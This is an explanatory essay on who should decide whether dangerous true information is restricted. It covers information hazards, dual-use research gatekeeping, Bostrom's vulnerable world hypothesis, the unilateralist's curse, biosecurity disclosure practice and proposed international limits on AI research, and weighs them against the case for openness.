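# Restricting Dangerous Knowledge: Who Decides What Is Safe to Know

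## What dangerous knowledge is, and the ways to restrict it

Some true information can help a person do great harm, and governments, scientists and companies have long tried to limit who gets it. They have classified nuclear physics, fought over the spread of strong encryption, argued about printing the details of virus experiments and, more recently, kept capable AI models behind services they control. Somebody has to know a fact to judge that it is too dangerous to share, so every restriction divides people into those who know and those who don't. Those who don't know cannot easily check the decision, because the evidence for it is part of what the others are withholding. A gatekeeper is a person or body that decides who may learn, publish or use something.

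Francis Bacon gave an early description of such a group in *New Atlantis* (1627), a fable set on an unknown island. The island's science belongs to the Fathers of Salomon's House, a college whose fellows build cannon stronger than any in Europe. Twelve of the fellows travel abroad under false nationalities and bring home books and experiments, but they share little of the island's own knowledge. At home the fellows meet to decide which discoveries to publish, and they swear an oath to conceal the rest. They reveal some of these secrets to the state and withhold others. Bacon presents this arrangement as an ideal, and he describes nobody who could overrule the fellows or find out years later that they had concealed a cure along with a weapon.

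### Dual use and information hazards

Knowledge is dual-use when it serves both beneficial and harmful ends. A locksmith and a burglar, for example, can learn from the same manual. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) states that "scientific knowledge is commonly dual-use." Because so much knowledge is dual-use, the label alone is little help in deciding what to restrict.

The US government uses a narrower category, "dual use research of concern". Salloch's *The dual use of research ethics committees* (2018) reports that it covers life sciences research that "can be reasonably anticipated" to yield knowledge, products or technologies that someone could directly misapply, with broad consequences for public health, agriculture, the environment or national security. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) cites "reasonably anticipated" as an example of the vague standards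 that the government has sometimes asked non-experts to apply. Experts may not do much better, because it is hard to know how someone will misuse a finding without unusual insight into that person's mind and plans, as *Prevention of the Development or Use of Biological Weapons* observes.

Writers on the subject often speak of a dual-use dilemma. *Awareness of the dual-use dilemma in scientific research* describes the problem that the same piece of work can be used for good or harm, and it is not always clear how to prevent the misuse without losing the benefit. Salloch dislikes the word "dilemma", partly because scientists who don't feel torn will conclude that they have no problem. The word also suggests a choice between full permission and a complete ban, when most real decisions fall somewhere in between.

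The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied the other basic term, "information hazard", in *Information Hazards* (2011). It means a risk that comes from spreading true information, or from the chance that it will spread, where the information "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". The definition excludes falsehoods, though they also do damage. Convergence Analysis' *What are information hazards?* corrects two common misreadings. An information hazard is a risk, so it can exist even if no harm ever follows. The person who learns the information is also often not the one in danger, and in the most important cases the harm falls on other people. In the discussion below the post, its author adds that hazardous information can still be worth sharing, because the benefits may outweigh the risk.

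Bostrom sorts these hazards first by how the information travels. A data hazard lies in specific detail, such as the four digits that open a neighbour's bicycle lock. An idea hazard needs no detail, because a capable person can fill in the rest. A pupil who hears that a note from home gets you out of sports can work out the wording unaided. An attention hazard arises when someone draws attention to information, even if it is already public. Putting up a sign against climbing the low part of a wall shows everybody where the wall is low. A template hazard comes from an example that people copy, often without noticing, as when an aspiring stylist reads too much bad writing. A signalling hazard comes from what an action reveals about the person who takes it. The serious academics best able to study a topic may avoid it if it attracts cranks, for fear of looking like cranks themselves. Bostrom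 also lists a sixth mode, evocation, in which a vivid account provokes a harmful reaction that a dry one would not.

Bostrom then sorts the same hazards by effect, from strengthening an enemy to spoiling the end of a film. Arguments about restriction mostly concern the more serious effects, but the mode of transfer matters there too, because it affects what a gatekeeper can do. An editor can cut data from a paper, but cutting an idea is much harder, since a successful demonstration reveals it whatever details the paper omits. Restriction can also cause harm by drawing attention, because an adversary who notices an attempt at concealment may infer that the secret is worth having. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, in his view a rather dull book, which became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

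*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that AI language models can enable people with limited training in bioscience to perform at or above expert level on computer-based biology tasks. The authors describe this finding as an attention hazard. They published it anyway, arguing that concealment would obscure a fast-changing risk and hold back efforts to govern it, but they left out operational detail that could help someone misuse the models. In Bostrom's terms, they withheld the data and accepted the attention hazard. As far as their statement shows, the authors made this choice themselves.

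### Five points of restriction

Publication is one of five points at which someone can intervene to prevent a harmful use of knowledge, and different people control each point.

| Point of restriction | Who usually holds the gate | What a refusal looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Doing the research | Funders, research institutions, the scientists themselves | The funder declines the grant |
| Publishing it | The author, then the journal; the state, where it can classify | The journal rejects the paper or cuts details |
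| Access to a dataset or model | The company or agency that keeps it | The keeper turns down an applicant |
| The materials needed to use it | Suppliers, under state rules | The supplier leaves the order unfilled |
| The harmful act itself | The state | Police and prosecutors pursue the offender |

A ban on research has one advantage over the other options, which is that nobody has to guard a secret that nobody has discovered. But somebody must predict what an experiment would reveal before anyone has run it. The White House took this approach on July 20, 2026, when it approved a policy against "dangerous gain-of-function" research. Gain-of-function research alters an organism's properties, for instance by making a virus spread more easily. According to ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a summary by the federal health preparedness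 office, the policy prohibits federal funding for such work and for some research abroad, and it replaces a 2024 policy on the oversight of dual-use research. Researchers, institutions and funding agencies must each attest that a project falls outside the prohibited categories. In the policy itself, the United States Government (2026) holds that certain research should not happen "in any circumstance", but the policy works by restricting funding, so it has the most power over people who need federal money.

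Once the research exists, the author decides whether to submit it and the journal decides whether to print it. Journals had little preparation for this. *One Study, Two Paths*, a 2012 article, describes a survey of 400 life sciences journals by Resnik and colleagues at a US environmental health institute. Of the 155 journals that replied, 7.7% (about a dozen) had a written policy on dual-use manuscripts. One editor had reviewed what turned out to be a dual-use paper without having heard the term. American editors also had few options. A 1985 presidential directive let scientists publish fundamental research freely unless the government classified it, with no option in between. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* finds that editors facing worrying virus papers have almost always chosen to publish in full. Once a paper is published, controlling access to it is nearly impossible,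 and *Dual-Use Research Debates and Public Health* says that discussion of the risks nearly always comes too late.

Controlled access is a middle option between publishing and secrecy, in which people can use a dataset or model while its keeper holds on to it. At the US National Institutes of Health, committees of agency employees already screen requests for human genetic data. They do this to protect privacy, but *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* treats such oversight as a precedent for governing new data on dangerous pathogens. The keeper of an AI model is normally the company that trained it. The company can offer the model through a service where it monitors use and can close accounts, which is known as structured access. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) discusses a strict version for sensitive research, open only to trusted academic or government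 institutions, with identity checks and detailed audits. The company can instead release open weights, which means that it publishes the model's trained parameters so that anyone can download, run and modify them. It can't later return that model to controlled access, because it can't recall the copies people have made.

Materials are easier to guard than facts. Knowledge passes informally from one person to another, as Salloch points out, while diverting equipment and artefacts from a laboratory takes more organisation. US statutes such as the Patriot Act and the Bioterrorism Act control who may obtain, transfer and store dangerous biological, chemical and radiological materials. Private companies that make DNA to order also commonly ask customers to prove who they are and say how they intend to use it. *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?* (2026) suggests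 this practice as a model for robotics. Such checks can leave the science entirely public, but they don't prevent harm that requires only a computer and the information.

At the last point of restriction, the state forbids and punishes a harmful act but doesn't restrict the knowledge behind it. Internationally, the Biological Weapons Convention bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, though Salloch notes that it offers no concrete provisions for national governments. For most dual-use knowledge, people ask only for a ban on the act. No one classifies chemistry textbooks, for example, even though poisoners might read them. The approach looks weaker when a single act could kill very many people, or when the offender doesn't fear punishment.

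No single group controls all five gates. The WHO's *Q&A on governing dual use research* asks governments to involve scientists, educators, funders, publishers and the public, and Salloch also finds that responsibility is shared among many parties. Sharing responsibility keeps any one group from deciding everything, but it also makes it easy for each to assume that another has done the checking. It works best when different people do the thinking, the buying and the laboratory work, which automation may change. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* attributes the distinctive danger of automated research to a system that combines knowledge, planning, procurement and physical execution. Its recommendations include limits on autonomous purchasing and human sign-off for high-risk experiments, which would in effect restore the separation between steps that automation removes.

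### Whether it works, what it costs and who answers for it

People who argue about these restrictions tend to treat three largely independent questions as one. The first is whether a restriction works, in the sense that fewer people can do the harm, or can do it only later. The second is whether its benefits outweigh its drawbacks. The third is whether anyone can hold the people who impose it to account.

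Even writers sympathetic to restriction are cautious about whether it works. *Prevention of the Development or Use of Biological Weapons* calls for a process to review risky research, but predicts that it will be difficult to manage the problem without also limiting science inappropriately, "with uncertain effects on increasing security".

The drawbacks of restriction are easier to see. In medicine, preventing research can do harm, as can promoting it, because the same work produces vaccines and diagnostics. Secrecy can also obstruct international cooperation and independent safety research. In *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (Infection Control Today, 2026), infectious disease experts said the July 2026 policy could leave the country less prepared for future outbreaks. That objection could stand even if the policy stopped every experiment it targets. Bostrom, who is often cited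 in support of caution, thinks that in many cases the best response to an information hazard is to proceed as though it did not exist, because ignorance has its own, often greater, dangers.

Accountability gets the least attention of the three. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues that if a field's rules let researchers withhold hazardous findings but don't settle who decides, by what criteria and with what accountability, the exception can become "a cover for selective opacity". The paper proposes a review committee for each decision, made up of the lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no tie to the study and at least one outside expert. The dangerous content stays secret, but the decision to withhold it can be audited. This is more than Salomon's House had, but it is only a partial remedy, since the outside expert has to see the material and so joins the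 people who know it.

Who sits on such a committee matters, because insiders have interests. Bostrom warns that policies restricting information have often served special interests, and he quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who argued that in a culture of secrecy, access to deeper secrets brings higher status. Salloch, by contrast, worries that scientists left to police themselves will tend to avoid restrictions. Both can be right, since officials with security clearances gain from secrecy and working scientists gain from publishing, and each group is likely to think its own preference prudent. Fear can weaken outside checks further. *Between Scylla and Charybdis* describes how, after the anthrax letters of 2001, governments came to treat dual-use biology as a security matter, which moved decisions into emergency politics and away from ordinary democratic rules.

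People who favour restricting dangerous knowledge think that restriction can work and that preventing the worst harms justifies its drawbacks. Defenders of openness doubt one or both of those claims, and many would distrust the gatekeepers even if they were persuaded. Others accept restriction in some cases, provided that the gatekeepers answer to somebody else. Critics of the leading AI companies question their motives, because a firm that calls its technology too dangerous to share may also profit when rivals can't have it. These views can be combined. A virologist might want a ban on one class of experiments, free publication of everything else, and an outside auditor for whoever decides what to ban.

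## The case for restricting some true information

People who favour restriction usually want to restrict very few findings, such as a simple method by which a small group could kill millions. They argue for withholding those findings in steps.

Nobody can undo publication. A journal can retract a paper and a website can delete a file, but readers keep their copies and remember what they learned. A researcher who withholds a finding can still publish it later, so waiting has some value whenever the researcher might learn more about the danger in the meantime.

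The second step is that a single malicious user may be enough to cause a disaster if the technique is sufficiently destructive. A town can put up with a few burglars because each does limited damage. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would commit an act of mass destruction if it were easy, whatever the punishment. In a world of about eight billion people, that makes more than 8,000, and an author who publishes openly cannot exclude them from the audience.

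The third step is to compare the possible harm of publishing now with the benefit. A catastrophe could kill a large share of humanity, or even cause extinction. The benefit is more limited, because the alternative is usually to publish later or to tell fewer people, so publishing now gains only the good the finding would do in the meantime. Suppose that publication carries a one in 10,000 chance of leading to an attack that kills ten million people. That is 1,000 deaths on average, so publishing a year early would have to save more than 1,000 lives to be worthwhile. If real cases resemble this hypothetical one, some true information should be withheld.

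The claim about benefits is the weakest part of the argument, because delay can also be catastrophic. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) suggests counting nature among the bad actors. Experiments on how bird flu might become contagious could help an attacker, but keeping them secret could make it harder for health agencies to spot a dangerous natural strain. When both publication and secrecy carry an open-ended risk, nobody can use the argument to choose between them without estimating which risk is larger.

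Bostrom answers another common reply, that somebody else will make the discovery anyway. He argues that if a scientist's work doesn't change when a discovery arrives, it wastes money and should stop for that reason. If it does, even a month's delay could matter, since a dangerous technology may pose a risk in every month before defences are ready.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck, and nobody knows how to un-invent a technology.

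Bostrom's example of a black ball is a world in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Real nuclear weapons require several kilograms of material that is very difficult and expensive to make. In that world, Leo Szilard, who conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, would have wanted to keep the discovery secret. But he could hardly persuade his colleagues to stop publishing without telling them why, and telling them would spread the secret. The government might close the physics departments, but it couldn't explain the closure in public, and the expelled students would try to guess the reason. Some would guess correctly, and some of those would tell their friends to impress them.

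The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one such ball. More exactly, Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation "extremely likely, unless civilization sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition". That condition is roughly the present world order. States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from breaking the law, the world has no reliable way to solve its most serious coordination problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so would badly harm them. "Devastation" means an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop in global output of more than 50% that lasts over a decade. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident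 that it is false.

Bostrom calls censorship "at best a stopgap measure" because other people can rediscover whatever one group conceals, even though his hypothesis might seem to support secrecy. He also estimates that halving the number of people who want mass destruction would cut the risk from weapons that are easy to make by only about 5% or 10%. Nobody knows whether ruining civilisation would take one attacker or many thousands, and halving the pool helps only if the number required falls between the old total and the new one. By the same reasoning, keeping knowledge of such a weapon from half of the people who would misuse it achieves little, except perhaps to buy time.

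Bostrom argues that the general remedy is policing good enough to stop almost every attempt, together with global governance strong enough to make every state take part. He illustrates the policing with a "freedom tag", a device with cameras and microphones that everyone would wear around the neck. Software would interpret the recordings in real time, and officers at monitoring stations would review anything suspicious. He chose the Orwellian name deliberately. He calculates that monitoring everyone in the world would cost about $140 per person per year, which in total is less than 1% of global output. He also argues that governments might need to build the system in advance, since a new discovery could leave them only days or hours to react.

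Total surveillance and world government might do more harm than the dangers they are meant to prevent, an obvious objection that Bostrom largely sets out himself. Total surveillance could protect a despot from rebellion or let an intolerant majority hunt down anyone who lives differently. If bad leaders took control of a world government, no rival state would remain to show that people could live better. A system built only for emergencies carries some of the same danger, because its owners can switch it on at any time. Intrusive policing might also create some of the enemies it is meant to catch.

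Bostrom's partial answer is to require several independent parties to consent before the system operates, and to let each official see only what the task requires. He admits that this might not be achievable in practice. He also thinks that some added risk of totalitarianism might be worth accepting. But he concludes only that the hypothesis gives a reason in favour of these powers, and that other reasons may outweigh it.

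The economist Robin Hanson doubts that the danger is growing. In a blog post called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he says he has yet to see a data series showing that small groups are becoming able to do more damage with guns, germs, planes or computers, as many people in technology think. He also worries that reasoning from very unlikely extremes produces bad policy, much as lawyers say that bad cases make bad law. His complaint about the evidence is fair, although a black ball could arrive without any trend before it.

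A person can take the hypothesis seriously without supporting freedom tags. The first steps Bostrom proposes are modest, including background checks for staff in certain laboratories and closer tracking of key materials. He would also slow the most dangerous lines of research and speed up protective ones, such as monitoring for disease outbreaks. These measures cover only some of the dangers, but they give far less power to whoever runs them than freedom tags would.

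### The unilateralist's curse

Even if everyone agreed that some findings should stay secret, someone would have to decide which ones, and the decision often falls to whoever knows about them. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) show in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that this leads to too much information being released, even when everyone wants only the common good. In one of their examples, scientists working on a vaccine accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think publication is too risky, but one disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference.

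Suppose that 20 researchers know of a finding whose release would do more harm than good, and that each independently has a 5% chance of misjudging it and releasing it. The chance that all 20 hold back is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so the chance that at least one releases it is about 64%. For N people with an individual error rate of p, the chance of release is 1 − (1 − p)^N. At the same 5% error rate, it would be about 23% with five researchers and 92% with 50.

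Each of these researchers judges correctly 19 times out of 20, so none of them is reckless, but the most optimistic one decides for everyone. Auctions have a similar problem, called the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder is likely to be the one who most overestimated the prize's value.

Giving each of the 20 researchers a veto makes it more likely that a useful finding is suppressed. If the finding is worth publishing and each researcher has a 5% chance of wrongly opposing it, the chance that at least one of them blocks it is again 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same curse in reverse, and they give the vetoes of the United Nations Security Council as an example. A cautious gatekeeper with an absolute veto is therefore no less prone to error than a lone publisher, though the gatekeeper's error is to suppress useful findings rather than to release harmful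 ones.

Pooling judgement does better than either rule. The table below keeps the 20 researchers and their 5% error rate.

| Rule | Chance that a harmful finding gets out | Chance that a useful finding stays secret |
|---|---|---|
| Any one can release | 64% | Almost zero |
| Two must favour release | 26% | Almost zero |
| Three must favour release | 8% | Almost zero |
| A majority must favour release | Almost zero | Almost zero |
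| Any one can block | Almost zero | 64% |

Requiring researchers to persuade even one or two colleagues before releasing a finding prevents most mistaken releases. This hardly ever suppresses a useful finding, because nearly all the researchers would have to misjudge it at once.

These results depend heavily on the assumption that people make their mistakes independently. Researchers who trained in the same field, read the same papers and compete for the same grants may well share their mistakes, in which case a committee of them offers less protection than its size suggests. In the extreme case, all 20 are right or wrong together. The chance of a wrongful release falls from 64% to 5%, but a vote is also wrong 5% of the time, so it adds nothing. For an intermediate case, suppose the group has a shared blind spot that matters for one harmful finding in ten. On those findings each researcher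 has an even chance of favouring release, and on the rest nobody errs. Each person's error rate is still 5%. The chance that somebody releases a harmful finding is now about 10%, so the curse is milder, but a majority vote fails about 4% of the time, when before it almost never failed. Bostrom and colleagues make the general point that voting reduces bias if people's biases are at least partly independent.

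Voting also requires the researchers to find each other and talk, but they may not know who else has the finding, and describing it to possible colleagues might be the very disclosure in dispute. If they cannot vote, Bostrom and colleagues suggest, each researcher can correct for the curse individually by demanding stronger evidence before acting. In their model, where a typical error has size 1, a person who alone is able to act should proceed whenever the estimated benefit is above zero. The threshold rises to 0.54 when two people are able to act and to 1 when four are. A simpler method is to imagine a vote among everyone who could release the finding and follow the likely result. Researchers can also pause until they can decide jointly, as American microbiologists did in 1974 when they suspended certain experiments on recombinant DNA until a conference could agree on safety rules.

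Bostrom and colleagues call the general rule a principle of conformity, and its weakness is the conformity it requires. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them presumably thought that nobody should. If he had followed an imagined vote among those people, the papers would have stayed secret. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a post on an online forum, notes that people tend to cite the curse when they want to stop someone else from acting.

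Bostrom and colleagues reply that successful mavericks may be more memorable than failed ones. One of their examples of failure is Thomas Austin, who released rabbits in Australia in 1859 on the theory that a few could do little harm. They add that the imaginary vote could include people outside the group, many of whom might have backed Ellsberg. This answer is sensible for government misconduct, where outsiders can judge what they would want to know. It is harder to apply to a weapon, because outsiders can't weigh a finding that nobody may describe to them. The choice of voters can also bias the result. A vote limited to people able to carry out a project leaves out everyone who thought it a bad idea and never learned how.

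### Advice for biologists

Biosecurity writers have turned these arguments into practical advice. Lewis and colleagues reject a single scale from openness to secrecy, because much biological information is dual-use and the danger depends on who might use it. They recommend predicting hazards before the work begins, asking how much a result would help good and bad actors, and disclosing it in the way that most disadvantages the bad ones.

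Some advocates of restriction judge a hazard by comparing building a weapon to solving a puzzle. A result matters more if it supplies the hardest missing piece, and less if many other pieces are still unknown. The hardest piece may be tacit knowledge, which is skill learned through practice that written instructions do not fully convey. Information is also more dangerous when it replaces something an attacker lacks, such as money or equipment, and a harmless result can become hazardous when a technique gets cheaper. When the degree of danger is uncertain, these advocates advise caution because underestimating it usually does more harm than overestimating it.

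Their advice also covers attention hazards, where the information is already public. Bostrom had pointed out that an attacker must search through a huge number of possible methods, and that a lively debate about the worst of them can shorten the search. Lewis and colleagues add that the risk depends on the kind of attacker one expects. A few highly skilled attackers will probably find an easy idea unaided, so sharing it adds little risk and helps defenders. If the attackers are numerous and unskilled, most might never think of the same idea unless it is publicised. They cite Al-Qaeda, which began a biological weapons programme after American officials had expressed concern about bioterrorism. Authors can therefore reduce the risk by not mentioning a possible misuse, even when an expert could infer it from the paper.

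Lewis and colleagues want decisions made early, before anyone has a result to fight over, because a public dispute about suppressing a paper also draws attention to it. But quiet decisions are difficult to oversee, because if scientists follow the advice not to mention a hazard, outsiders won't know there was anything to ask about.

Secrecy can also hide a mistake. In 2013 researchers reported what they believed was a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins could not neutralise. With the journal's agreement, they withheld its genetic sequence until someone could develop a treatment. This precaution also limited the number of groups that could work on one. When other laboratories obtained samples, their tests contradicted the original claims about both the sequence and the antitoxins. Lewis and colleagues conclude that wider disclosure might have done more good than harm. They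 judge a 2001 experiment on mousepox, a relative of smallpox, more severely, because at worst it could have helped someone make a smallpox virus that defeats vaccination. Their method has the merit of favouring secrecy in one case and openness in another, but someone still has to make the estimates.

### Proposals to restrict AI research

Some AI researchers now want to apply similar limits to their own field. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation in Berkeley. The drafters fear that superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, could cause human extinction. Unlike the biological argument, theirs doesn't depend on a malicious user, because they think a well-meaning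 developer could lose control of such a system.

The treaty would create a coalition led by the United States and China. It would ban the training of new AI models with more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, and inspectors would track the specialised chips needed for such training. But a limit on computing power would become less effective as training methods improved. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a developer would need less than half of one percent of the original amount after five years. The treaty would therefore also restrict research, including work on more efficient training methods and better AI chips. Members could not fund, teach or publish prohibited research.

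The proposed treaty's default secrecy is modeled on the "born secret" doctrine in US law, which treats nuclear weapons information as classified from the moment it exists, whoever produces it. A division of the treaty's technical body would decide which AI research to prohibit and which to monitor, and each country would set up a secure channel for people who accidentally discover a forbidden result. Specific applications such as medical AI and self-driving cars would remain legal.

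*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 measures that could help governments check compliance. Under one of them, prepublication review, organisations and researchers whose work comes close to the prohibited kind would submit their results to the authorities before publishing them. Software might do much of the screening. The precedents are nuclear secrecy and the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which lets the US government forbid the publication of certain patent applications. Researchers might also have to register their plans, although Scher concedes that it is hard to predict where a line of research will lead.

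Scher acknowledges serious practical difficulties. Nuclear weapons require rare materials, but an AI researcher can test many ideas on a small number of chips. Scher cites a finding that about half of the innovations behind two leading models took less computing power than eight high-end chips provide, an amount that inspectors could not reliably detect. Secret data centres are the hardest problem. Human experts are easier to watch, because perhaps only tens of thousands of people matter to the most advanced work. But AI systems are taking over more of that work, and copies of them are much harder to find than people. Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research, and perhaps all of it, by the time any treaty takes effect.

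The political difficulties may be greater still. Scher and colleagues write that restricting research is "normally a bad idea" and that governments do not yet have the will to adopt their treaty. They accept that a government could abuse the power to monitor computers and track researchers, and Scher names political repression and the suppression of legitimate research among the dangers. The treaty's research division could also propose changes to the definition of restricted research, so its remit might grow. Scher and colleagues recommend narrow powers, transparency and joint control by several countries. But they also want few countries, starting with two, to have a say in changing the treaty, so that it can respond quickly.

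Proponents of the new powers mainly defend them by arguing that the alternative concentrates power even more. They say that if a private company builds a superintelligence that obeys it, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in the world. This is a strong reply for anyone who expects superintelligence soon, but someone who thinks it is distant or impossible would see much less reason to create the new powers.

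## The case for keeping knowledge open

Many defenders of openness accept that true information can do harm. But they raise four independent objections to giving someone the power to decide which information is too harmful to share: the person may judge wrongly, the restrictions may leave potential victims unable to protect themselves, the person may abuse the power, and a community that cannot discuss its own reasons may stop thinking well.

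### Censors make mistakes

The philosopher John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that anyone who suppresses an opinion as false may be suppressing a truth, and decides the question for everybody else without letting them judge it. "All silencing of discussion is an assumption of infallibility," he wrote. One objection is that governments have to act on judgements that might be wrong, as when they levy taxes or go to war. Mill answered that people may act on a belief with confidence only when others have had full freedom to attack it. By taking away that freedom, censors lose the justification for their own confidence.

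In *The Normative Structure of Science* (1942), the American sociologist Robert Merton described a norm under which discoveries belong to the community and the discoverer keeps only the credit. Secrecy is the opposite of this norm. Aldous Huxley admired the genius of Henry Cavendish, who left important discoveries unpublished, but thought such a man "selfish and anti-social". Sharing also exposes errors, because other scientists can't check a result they can't see. Merton believed that fraud was rare in science because rival experts check each other's results, and he saw no good evidence that scientists are unusually honest.

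Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, thought that secrecy would also slow discovery. In *The Republic of Science* (1962), he imagines a group trying to finish a huge jigsaw puzzle quickly. They should work in sight of each other, so that whenever one of them fits a piece, the rest can see what has become possible. If they divided the pieces and worked separately, few of the pieces in any one pile would fit together, and if each had a complete duplicate set, the group would do little better than its best member. Scientists follow each other's progress by reading published results. Polanyi predicted that isolated scientists would each soon run out of worthwhile problems, and that a central authority directing their work would bring progress almost to a standstill.

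These arguments fit theories better than they fit recipes or exploits (ways of taking advantage of flaws in software). An editor who refuses to print instructions for making a poison gas is worried that they work, not claiming that they are false. Merton defined scientific knowledge as confirmed statements of regularities, which also fits a law of chemistry better than a set of instructions. But his own examples include practical methods. He quotes Réaumur, a French scientist who published a method of turning iron into steel and then had to answer people who thought he had given away secrets.

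Another of Mill's arguments does apply to recipes. Some censors say that they suppress an opinion because it is harmful, whether or not it is true. Mill replies that whether it is harmful is also a matter of opinion, and needs just as much discussion. The editor with the poison gas recipe may therefore be wrong about the danger. Scientists have made such mistakes. Researchers withheld the genetic sequence of a botulinum toxin that was supposedly untreatable, and they turned out to be wrong about the toxin. In Undark's *The Threat of Self-Censorship in Science* (2023), the psychologist Cory Clark says that scientists who keep quiet to prevent harm might deserve praise, but that nobody knows whether their predictions of harm are accurate.

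People who favour restriction can reply that a legislature can debate poison gas without reading the instructions for making it, and that a jigsaw missing one piece is still almost complete. They can add that if nobody knows in advance what picture the pieces will form, as Polanyi stresses, the picture might be a weapon. This reply works well against publishing a recipe that has little scientific use. It is weaker when the recipe is also the evidence for a scientific claim, as the toxin's sequence was, because outsiders then need the dangerous part to find any mistake.

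### Defenders need to know

People cannot protect themselves from a danger they are not allowed to study. A bank can't fix a software flaw it doesn't know about, and a thief may already have found it. Cryptographers publish their ciphers partly so that other experts can try to break them. However, publishing a flaw tells thieves about it as well as the bank.

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, offer a way to work out whether publishing knowledge helps attackers or defenders more. The first factor is counterfactual possession, their term for whether people would get the knowledge even if nobody published it. If attackers already have it or will soon discover it, publication mostly helps defenders. Counterfactual possession is one part of marginal risk, the danger a release adds to what people could already do. How much attackers gain also depends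 on whether they have the skill and equipment to use what they read. Defenders' gains depend on how many more people will look for a fix once they know of the problem, whether a good fix exists, and how hard it is to put into use.

The table uses invented numbers to illustrate how much these conditions matter. It compares how long people would be exposed, on average, if the discoverer kept quiet or published. It assumes that defenders start work on a fix only when they learn of a danger, and that attackers use a method as soon as they have it.

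| | A flaw in software | A way to make a virus more dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that attackers find it unaided | 50% | 1% |
| Time before anyone notices an attack | 50 weeks | None |
| Time to fix the problem | 2 weeks | 100 weeks |
| Average exposure if the discoverer keeps quiet | 26 weeks | 1 week |
| Exposure if the discoverer publishes | 2 weeks | 100 weeks |

Publication is far better for a software flaw than for a virus, because a software maker can often write a patch quickly and send it to users over the internet. A vaccine takes much longer, since somebody has to develop, test and manufacture it, and then persuade people to accept an injection. This difference is only a tendency, though. If people find software flaws faster than the makers can fix them, or if users don't install the patches, publishing the flaws becomes more dangerous.

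Shevlane and Dafoe mainly complain that AI researchers borrowed ideas about publishing from computer security without checking whether the two fields are similar. They discuss Rowan Zellers, an advocate of open release whose team built a fake news generator and released it, arguing that it was also the best tool for detecting its own output. This helps defenders, but a detector protects readers only if websites install it and readers heed its warnings. Fake news exploits people's trust, which nobody can fix quickly with a software patch. Another advocate they discuss, Aaron Gokaslan, helped rebuild an OpenAI text generator that the company had not yet fully released. The rebuild showed that other people could make the system themselves, a possibility called counterfactual possession.

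Supporters of restriction have a good answer to the defence argument, which is to tell only the defenders. In the table's software example, a private warning to the software maker would start the two weeks of repair work without informing every attacker. In the virus example, a private warning to vaccine developers would likewise let them start work on a vaccine. On those numbers, private disclosure is better than either silence or publication.

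Warning defenders privately works only if the discoverer knows who they are and they act on the warning. A company might ignore it because a repair costs money and its customers don't know they need one. The person with the best idea for a fix might be a stranger in another field. Defence is therefore a strong reason to publish when fixes are easy and the people who could help are unknown, but a weak one when a fix takes years and only a few laboratories could produce it. Shevlane and Dafoe compare only misuse and protection against it, so a discovery that helps attackers slightly more than defenders might still be worth publishing if it also cures a disease.

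### Secrecy gives power to those who keep it

In *Secrets* (1982), the philosopher Sissela Bok says that every lie needs a justification but not every secret does (excerpted by Richard Lee). Her examples of benign secrecy include intimacy and the secret ballot (Time, *The Public Life of Secrecy*). But she also thinks that secret practices protect some people's liberty at the expense of others', and that they "tend to spread and invite abuse" (quoted in Kirkus Reviews).

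Bok begins from two presumptions. The first is equality, which means that if some people may legitimately keep a kind of secret, everyone may, unless there are special considerations. The second is that individuals should have partial control over what others know of their personal lives. She does not make this control complete, because that would ignore people whom a secret injures or betrays. The second presumption gives little support to a weapons laboratory or an AI company, since its secrets are not personal. Under the first, such an organization has to explain why it may know something that others may not. Danger could be a reason, but somebody has to be able to check that the danger is real.

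An agency that classifies a report can conceal its own mistakes along with the hazardous details, and outsiders often can't check. In *States of Secrecy*, Vermeir and Margócsy (2012) argue that a secret's contents often matter less than its effect on people. Secrecy ranks those who know above those who don't. Vermeir and Margócsy say that governments and entrepreneurial researchers have often used scientific secrets to manipulate the beliefs of rivals and the public, not necessarily to protect knowledge. If so, a secret may impress people even when it contains very little.

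Companies also have a profit motive for secrecy. Merton thought shared science was incompatible with treating technology as private property, and he quoted an 1897 American court ruling that an inventor "may withhold the knowledge of it from the public". Some scientists responded by patenting their own work to make sure the public could use it. Kempner, Merz and Bosk (2011), in *Forbidden Knowledge*, note that industrial research sponsors have kept findings as trade secrets and suppressed results that could reduce their earnings.

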